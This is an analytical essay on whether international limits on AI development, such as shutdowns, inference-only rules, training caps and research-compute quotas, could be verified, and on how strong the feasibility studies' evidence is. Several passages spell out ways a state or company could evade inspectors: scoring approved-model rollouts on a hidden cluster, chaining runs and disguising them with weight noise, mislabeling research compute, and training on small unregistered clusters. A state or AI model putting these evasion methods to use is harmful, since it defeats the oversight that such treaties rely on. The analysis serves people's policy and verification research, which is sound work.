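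Many chips might have to stay off at first. The drafters write that current technology would probably require either constant on-site monitoring or a shutdown until better methods mature. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites until better verification tools allowed the data centers to reopen. However, the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could apparently block an order to power off its own chips.

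A complete shutdown would end every AI service that runs in a data center and leave about $600 billion of hardware idle. The drafters wanted to preserve these services, partly because countries would have more reason to join if members could keep using AI under supervision.

A state could also turn its chips back on. The drafters considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that the extra warning time wasn't clearly worth the loss, because they thought inspectors could track chips and verify their use. Someone less confident about verification would have more reason to favor destroying them.

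### Running only approved models

A less drastic ban would let owners run models from an agreed list but not train new ones. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) defines "inference-only verification" as checking that monitored chips only run permitted models, and contrasts it with training verification, which checks that training stays within agreed limits. According to Lui, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes starting with inference-only verification and adding verified training later.

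The case for this order is mainly technical. Training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so the MIRI drafters suggest that slow cables could allow inference while effectively preventing training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a terabyte in size. If each rack of chips could send only 10 megabytes a second (a limit chosen for illustration), it would need 28 hours to send one full set of changes to the weights. Ordinary training exchanges these changes about once a second. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo would reduce the delay, so the limit might slow training without stopping it.

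With an approved list, the Verifier can also check a sample of the outputs by re-executing them with the approved model. Suppose a forbidden run produced a million outputs that the approved model wouldn't reproduce. If the Verifier reran one output in 100,000, it would expect to catch ten of them, and its chance of missing them all would be about 1 in 22,000. It wouldn't have to judge how much training had taken place or how capable the new model was.

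These tools aren't ready either. In an initial test, Amodo Design took about 24 hours to provably erase a single rack of chips, while one of the standards in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* requires erasing memory every few minutes. The author guesses that governments might need a year to put such measures in place, and that developers would then need at least another year to invent training methods that got around them, if they could at all. That would give governments about two years to develop something better, assuming AI doesn't greatly speed up the search for a workaround.

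On December 1, 2026, Lui objected to placing all or most technical and political bets on inference-only verification, but did not call it useless or argue for rushing into training verification. Training verification is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue, which governments may well want. Even the draft treaty lets its technical body make exceptions for things like medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. If researchers had built only inference-only tools by the time governments agreed on a cap, the Verifier could not check the training that the cap permitted.

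Under a training ban, approved models might still do dangerous work, such as research toward superintelligence. The MIRI drafters write that this is much harder to check for than whether anyone is creating a new AI. In August 2025, they thought that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. By July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies were asking the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. If approved models can discover better algorithms, the compute needed to train a dangerous model could keep falling even while states obeyed the ban.

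### When running a model is part of training

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to separate inference from training. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Producing each attempt, called a rollout, is ordinary inference. NVIDIA (2026) writes that inference "drives this process".

The two kinds of work don't have to happen in the same program or at the same time. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, explain that production systems use one program to generate text and another to evaluate it and calculate the weight changes. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*, describe systems in which the first program keeps generating while the second updates the model, so the model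 learns from text that an older version generated. For tasks in which the model uses software tools, training worked with text 64 updates old.

A state could exploit this separation. Its declared data center could run an approved model on millions of mathematics problems, in full view of the Verifier, and send the answers to what looks like an ordinary customer. A smaller hidden cluster could then score the answers and use them for training. Every answer would pass re-execution, because the approved model produced it. Slow cables wouldn't do much to prevent this, since a trillion tokens of text take up roughly 4 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive.

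But the approved model's answers would become out of date as the hidden model changed. An age of 64 updates is small compared with the 20,000 in a long run that Shen and colleagues report. To continue, the state would have to load the new weights onto its declared chips, where the Verifier might notice them, or produce later rollouts on hidden chips. It could still use the old answers for distillation, where their age matters less.

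To rule this out, the Verifier would need to know what happened to the answers after they left the building, which no sensor on the chips can detect. Ord argues more generally in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of growing inference on AI governance depend crucially on whether that inference serves users or is part of a training program inside the company.

### Measuring training under a cap

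Under a cap, the Verifier has to measure training, and the treaty has to define what to count. The MIRI draft counts operations either in the number format the chip used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever gives the higher total, so a developer can't reduce the count by switching formats.

Rollouts are a bigger problem. If a developer spent 80 percent of a run's compute on rollouts (an illustrative figure) and only the remaining 20 percent counted, it could use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total under a cap of 10²⁴. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning, which suggests that rollouts count. The Verifier would then have to distinguish them from customer requests that look the same on the chip.

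The Verifier must also work out which runs belong together. A company could declare ten runs of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, each legal under the draft. If every run started from the weights the previous one produced, the final model would have received 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, nine times the limit. Comparing fingerprints of the weights might reveal the connection, but an exact fingerprint changes completely if a single weight changes, so the company could hide the connection by adding a little noise to the weights. A stronger rule would require the company to show that every run started from either a model it had already declared or random numbers the Verifier could reproduce.

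Small runs can add up too. The draft doesn't require approval below 10²² FLOP, and a hundred runs just under that size would together come close to the cap. A site with 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed could complete about 350 such runs in a day.

For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft requires the developer to submit all its training code and data in advance, with an estimate of the total FLOP, and to use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the technical body can ask for copies of the model at any stage. These rules, none of which a shutdown would need, would probably let inspectors link most declared runs, but would also show them things that developers work hard to keep secret.

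The draft sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. Many of these models already exceed 10²⁴ FLOP and have publicly available weights, so nobody can prevent people from using them. By the drafters' own figures, someone could break the stricter limit after about 73 days of training on 16 H100s, and the treaty doesn't require a cluster that small to be registered or monitored.

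### Limiting the share of compute spent on research

A cap on training also leaves research free to continue, unless the treaty restricts it separately. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that delaying only training runs would lead to a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements. Progress could jump once training resumed, or other countries could steal the improvements in the meantime. Lifland prefers to limit the share of compute a company uses for AI research, for example to 10 percent.

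In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) worked out how to check such a limit. All three helped write *AI 2040*, so their agreement isn't independent support. In their scheme, each company logs every job's chip-hours, along with details such as who ran it and which model and data it used. The company converts the hours into a common unit and uses AI and human reviewers to decide which jobs help make models more capable. Rollouts count as internal inference, and the log records whether conversations with customers feed into training. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor checks them.

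In one example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for research that makes its models more capable and another 2 percent for customer conversations that it later trains on, for a total of 66 percent. After a slowdown, that total falls to 20 percent, while the share serving customers rises to 51 percent.

The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as harmless, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10 percent of the compute in that category were mislabeled, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabeled project, though someone would still have to recognize it from the description.

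Dean and Larsen don't think this basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, "even under significant adversarial pressure". This is an estimate for a proposed system, and no trial audit has tested it.

For the error to stay that low, the records would have to cover all the compute a company uses, including any outside its own data centers. The company and the auditor would also need to agree on what counts as research that makes models more capable, which Dean and Larsen concede is hard to define precisely. They warn that companies could get both the records and the classification of research wrong without anyone explicitly deciding to deceive, because staff would have an incentive to interpret unclear cases in the company's favor. They also want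 companies to report through a channel where false statements are punished, such as financial disclosures.

Whether a 6 percent error is acceptable depends on the rule. If the error is 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 20 percent for research might be using 26 percent. That would still be far below the original 66 percent, so the limit would have achieved most of its purpose. Under a training cap, the same error could hide an entire violation. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6 percent is 60,000, which is enough to reach the draft treaty's cap in about 12 hours and the highest proposed caps in about 16 months.

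### From auditing companies to auditing states

Dean and Larsen designed their scheme for companies, which have to obey laws they didn't write. They suggest that companies first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move to a channel with greater legal liability. Legal penalties would do little against a government that had ordered the deception, since it could protect the company and pressure a domestic auditor. The other side would want its own inspectors or a neutral body to do the audit.

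Inspectors would also have to cover more organizations. A state could move research to another company, a university or a military laboratory, so an accurate audit of one developer would reveal little about the country as a whole.

The logs would also be sensitive, since a rival's intelligence service would want the code, datasets, user identities and many transcripts in them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* accepts this risk. It proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier AI companies, with read-only access to corporate communications, work logs, code and records of compute use, and argues that this could robustly verify limits on AI development without new technology if governments had the political will. Inspectors with that much access could probably catch many mislabeled projects, but each government would have to let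 its rival read its leading companies' code. In *AI 2040*, countries make all AI research public, which would leave inspectors fewer secrets to steal but is a much larger concession than a limit on research compute.

A percentage cap may also be hard to negotiate between countries with unequal amounts of compute. Based on Epoch AI's ownership figures for 2025, a 20 percent limit would allow the five largest American owners 2.8 million H100-equivalents for research and Chinese customers 224,000, not counting smuggled chips. Either country could increase its allowance by buying more chips, or by running pointless jobs and reporting them as work for customers. A fixed amount of research compute for each country would remove both incentives, but the United States would have to give up some of its advantage or persuade China to accept it.

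## Does finding no fatal obstacle show that verification would work?

Nobody has run a complete scheme for verifying a shutdown, a training cap or a limit on AI research. The case that one would work is still mostly theoretical. Researchers looked for a fatal obstacle, didn't find one, and concluded that verification is possible, at least in principle.

Saying that a limit is verifiable "in principle" can mean very little. Harack and colleagues define verifiability in theory so that a limit on large training runs can meet the definition even if no Verifier ever manages to get the evidence that a breach would leave. They use this test only to choose which agreements to study. Showing that verification would work in practice requires a stronger argument.

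### The arguments, step by step

Baker and colleagues report that they could outline "plausible ways to address every implementation challenge we identified". They take this to suggest that states could build six layers of verification, each giving meaningful evidence of compliance. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

- If the Verifier completes every task in the framework, no large violation can remain.
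- The authors found all the challenges that could defeat the Verifier.
- They outlined a plausible answer to each challenge they found.
- Answers that look plausible on paper will work once engineers have built them and a government has attacked them.

The claim about the framework is a matter of logic, because Baker and colleagues designed the tasks so that compliance follows if all of them succeed. Readers can judge whether the answers are plausible. But they can't tell by reading whether the list of challenges is complete or whether plausible answers work, because those are empirical questions. Baker and colleagues don't claim that the answers work yet.

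Harack and colleagues argue from pessimism instead:

- The proposed schemes would work even if all four pessimistic assumptions came true.
- A scheme that works in hard conditions also works in easier ones.
- Real conditions will be no harder than the assumed ones.
- Therefore the schemes would work in reality.

It is almost a truism that a verification scheme that works under pessimistic assumptions would also work under conditions that are easier in every respect that matters. Whether real conditions are easier, and whether the scheme works under the pessimistic assumptions, are empirical questions. Making the assumptions more pessimistic supports only the claim that real conditions are easier. For example, assuming that training spreads efficiently across many sites makes the test harder, but it doesn't show that a scheme would pass. Harack and colleagues write only that such plans "could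 work".

### Why argue this way at all?

Baker and colleagues can reply that they were trying to identify research problems, not to certify a treaty. They list 11 main problems for the three technical layers, and an appendix adds others that they considered less pressing. Someone deciding what research to fund needs such a list, and it remains useful even if some of the proposed answers fail. Two years earlier, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker had started from the worry that verification might make AI agreements infeasible even if states agreed on the rules, and had studied nuclear treaties for ways to reduce the difficulty.

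The researchers also acknowledge limits to their studies. Baker and colleagues write that their list of mechanisms and their analysis may not be comprehensive, and Harack and colleagues call omissions and errors "inevitable" in work of this scope. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, leaving out legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes. Scher and Thiergart explain that, ideally, states might approve a model only after its developer had made a convincing case that it was safe, but that the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for them to analyze how to verify this. They study compute thresholds as a stand-in.

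States have sometimes agreed to arms control without mature verification tools, but not always. Until 1987, nuclear arms treaties relied on what each side could observe for itself. States accepted a ban on biological weapons with no formal verification, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Baker and colleagues note that the ban has been "notoriously violated". According to Harack and colleagues, states held out for decades on a chemical weapons ban until they had solved verification. The resulting treaty allows challenge inspections, but no state had carried one out when Baker and colleagues wrote. Harack and colleagues expect states to demand a lot of certainty about AI because so much may be at stake, which makes the chemical weapons ban the closer parallel for a training cap.

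A better defense is that demanding proof first would be circular. Nobody can prove that a network tap works before someone pays for it, and few people will pay if experts have already declared the project hopeless. Difficulties can also shrink quickly. In early 2025, Baker and colleagues estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the resources needed to run a model by about 500,000. In 2026, Anthropic's FlashProve reduced the factor to about 72, on a different model and chip. A government that had dropped the idea because of the earlier estimate would have made a mistake.

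This defends doing the research. It doesn't show that a government could rely on the result.

### Ten steps at 90 percent

Suppose a scheme needs ten things to go right. Inspectors have to find the chips, seals have to hold, devices have to record all the traffic, and so on. If each has an independent 90 percent chance of working, the chance that all ten work is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The scheme will probably fail, even though each step will probably work. For a 90 percent chance overall, each step would need to be about 99 percent reliable.

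In a scheme that needs all ten of its steps to work, each with a 90 percent chance, the steps may not be independent. If they all succeeded or failed together, perhaps because they relied on the same research program, the scheme would have a 90 percent chance of working. If each step failed only when the other nine worked, the chance could be zero. The ten separate estimates therefore aren't enough to determine the scheme's chance of working, and someone has to study how the steps fit together.

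Improving one part can also make another worse, as Daley warns. For example, Confidential Computing conflicts with network taps. Researchers could have a good solution to each problem on their list and still lack a design in which all the solutions work together.

Baker and colleagues reasonably reply that a scheme with several layers can survive the failure of one. Their main list contains four problems for on-chip checks, three for network taps and four for sensors. The table shows the chance that engineers would solve all the problems in a layer if the problems were independent and equally hard.

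| Chance of solving each problem | On-chip layer works | Network-tap layer works | Sensor layer works | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 13% | 6% | 23% |
| 70% | 24% | 34% | 24% | 62% |
| 90% | 66% | 73% | 66% | 97% |

Having alternatives helps enormously at 90 percent but not very much at 50 percent, and "plausible" could describe any of these rows. Baker and colleagues included a mechanism if it "at least plausibly" met their criteria, such as robustness and cost, or if it strengthened another that did, but they didn't attach a probability to "plausibly". The table's figures for the layers are also optimistic, because the list includes only some of the problems and the sensor layer will probably need the trusted clusters that appear under network taps.

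### Attacks that nobody has listed

Baker and colleagues looked for weaknesses in each mechanism, improved it and looked again, stopping when further work seemed to need "a substantial research project of its own". That is a sensible place for a survey to stop, but this one would miss any attack that takes a research project to discover.

Building a tool can reveal weaknesses that were hard to measure on paper. Power metering, one of the ideas in the 2025 study, proved very imprecise on its own when Baker helped test it a year later.

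Harack and colleagues make four pessimistic assumptions, but a verification scheme could still fail for reasons these don't cover. The assumptions don't address whether anyone can secure a neutral data center, whether the cryptography will hold, or whether states will find one another's old chips. The pessimistic case also leaves out the verification of AI agents and systems that use outside tools, which the paper calls an "underexplored challenge". This is a large gap, because many current AI products are of this kind.

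The usual way to look for unknown attacks is to ask people who didn't build the system to break it. This mostly hasn't happened. Baker and colleagues did their own red teaming, playing the attacker themselves, and list red teaming by world-class outsiders as future work. Harack and colleagues suggest repeated contests with rewards for finding flaws. Dean and Larsen attacked their own accounting scheme and judged the basic version too weak, so authors can find real problems in their own work. But authors are likely to try the attacks they had in mind when they designed the defense.

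### Who was asked?

Baker and colleagues used their 18 interviews to check their findings. They chose people from their own professional networks, authors whose papers they had read, and experts whom the first interviewees recommended. This is a practical way to find specialists in a small field, but it probably favors people who already consider the subject promising. The interviewers asked whether they had missed any major challenges, and sometimes showed people draft figures from the report. Showing the figures makes errors in them easier to spot, but it may also keep people's attention on what the figures already include.

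Many of the computer security experts from universities and industry pointed out that the scenarios differed from the threats they usually study. A security engineer can normally trust somebody, such as the chip designer or the cloud company, but in these scenarios a government might have ordered all of them to cooperate in the deception.

Eighteen experts can also all miss a fatal flaw. If one expert in ten would notice a particular flaw, 18 experts chosen at random have a 15 percent chance of all missing it. If only one in 50 would notice it, the chance is 70 percent.

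The study used unclassified sources, and partly for this reason its main list of open problems includes none for whistleblower programs, interviews or national intelligence, the layers of verification that could start soonest. Classified information could change the study's conclusion in either direction, because intelligence agencies may know better ways to find hidden sites and better ways to hide them.

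The studies share advisers as well as authors. Baker and colleagues thank Shavit, Scher, Thiergart, Harack and Onni Aarne for feedback or discussion. Aarne and Scher also co-wrote the report by Harack and colleagues, who credit Shavit's scheme as the main inspiration for much of their own. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the measures in eight proposals and found that most were slight variants of the same approaches. Comments from the people who know the subject best surely improved each study, but the overlap also means that the same blind spot could appear in all of them.

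Separate teams would be valuable because the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many attacks both missed. Suppose one team lists 20 possible attacks and another lists 15, with ten on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the attacks that the second team found. If it found the same share of all attacks, there are about 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing. Now suppose the second team had read the first team's draft, and 14 of its 15 attacks were on both lists. The same method would give a total of about 21, so almost none would appear to be missing. Even with separate teams, the estimate would probably be too low, because both teams are likely to miss attacks that are hard to think of.

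### Critics and their answers

Some critics think limiting AI by treaty is misguided. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) summarized the skeptics' argument that AI is exceptionally hard to control because it is a general-purpose technology developed by civilians. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further and call meaningful verification "almost impossible against an adversary regime". They point out that one model can write a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign and help design a protein on the same day, without any change that an inspector could see. In their view, nobody can inspect or cap the chip-hours, model weights, engineers and electricity that matter in the competition. They expect China to cheat while American law holds American companies to the treaty.

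The example of the versatile model is a strong objection to rules about how people use AI, but a weaker one to a training cap, which restricts how a model is made. Still, chips look the same from outside whatever they are computing. The claim that chip-hours can't be capped is also in tension with Dodge and Hochberg's recommendation to deny chips to China and its allies, including chips already in circulation, because the United States would need to know where chips go. They concede that current controls leak badly, so they may believe that chips are hard to track but still worth the effort, which is roughly the view in the feasibility studies too.

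Their historical argument is harder to answer. Other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing effective about it, so better detection wouldn't have helped. Most of the feasibility studies leave out enforcement.

Defenders have replied to some of these doubts. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe concluded in 2023 that verifying AI agreements would be politically infeasible, and Harack and colleagues answer that the two hadn't considered technology that checks data without revealing it. That answer depends largely on a neutral data center that nobody has built, which moves the disagreement from politics to engineering. Aaron Scher argues in a talk on the draft treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that states have done similar things before, citing precedents such as the Montreal Protocol, which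 banned ozone-depleting chemicals. But Scher warns the audience not to conclude that the treaty would be normal or easy. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more confident that states can restrict frontier AI in ways that outsiders could verify and audit.

*If you can't trust then verify*, a forum essay, offers a more specific precedent. For two decades, American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory and x-rayed every container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did similar work in Utah. The two countries could keep the treaty without trusting each other. The inspectors could ignore small boxes because a missile has a minimum size, but a training run can be divided among many buildings, and the essay acknowledges that computers could be trickier. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) falls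 between the two camps, arguing that AI arms control would be challenging but might be feasible in some cases under the right conditions.

### Three meanings of "possible"

Critics and defenders would misunderstand each other less if they said which kind of possibility they meant. Three phrases would cover most cases:

- **No known barrier:** Researchers have described a scheme and looked for a reason why it couldn't work, without finding one. There may still be unsolved problems.
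- **Demonstrated in part:** Someone has built a necessary component and measured how well it works under stated conditions.
- **Demonstrated against an opponent:** People who didn't build the scheme have tried to defeat it, with the access and resources of a cheating state, and someone has measured how often they failed.

A complete scheme should get the same level as its least-tested necessary part, because a cheater will look for that part. The table applies this rule to each study's main claim, as it would relate to a training cap in December 2026.

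| Study | Main claim | Level for a whole training cap | A part with more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | A finished system would catch violations "with high probability" | No known barrier, but forged training records are unsolved | Re-execution: demonstrated in part |
| Wasil and colleagues | Ten methods "could detect" violations | No known barrier | Customs and sales records: tried against real smugglers, who often got through |
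| Scher and Thiergart | Verifying many agreements is "likely feasible", even very soon | No known barrier, if governments allow enough access | Counting chips at known sites: demonstrated in part |
| Baker and colleagues | States "could eventually verify compliance" | No known barrier | Power sensors: demonstrated in part, on single chips |
| Harack and colleagues | States could verify data-center rules after five years of serious effort | No known barrier | Proofs about a secret model's output: demonstrated in part |
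| Koopmanschap and Barten | Controlling hardware is "promising", but large hidden sites "cannot be ruled out" | No known barrier at monitored sites; a likely one for small hidden sites | Satellite searches: demonstrated in part, on sites that nobody was hiding |

The complete schemes establish at most "no known barrier", but the six claims are not equally strong. In Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, for example, inspectors at monitored sites could have the power cut if they can't tell what the chips are doing. Shavit's scheme has no such fallback if a forged record passes every test.

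Of the entries in the table, smuggling comes closest to a test against a real opponent, and the smugglers did well. But it tested export controls without the chip register and inspections that a treaty would add. Nuclear inspectors have also faced determined governments, but they learned to find plutonium and missiles rather than AI training.

Even the highest level should come with an estimated detection rate. If an outside team attacked a scheme 30 times and the Verifier caught every attempt, the true detection rate could still be as low as about 90 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That estimate would apply only to attacks like the ones the team tried.
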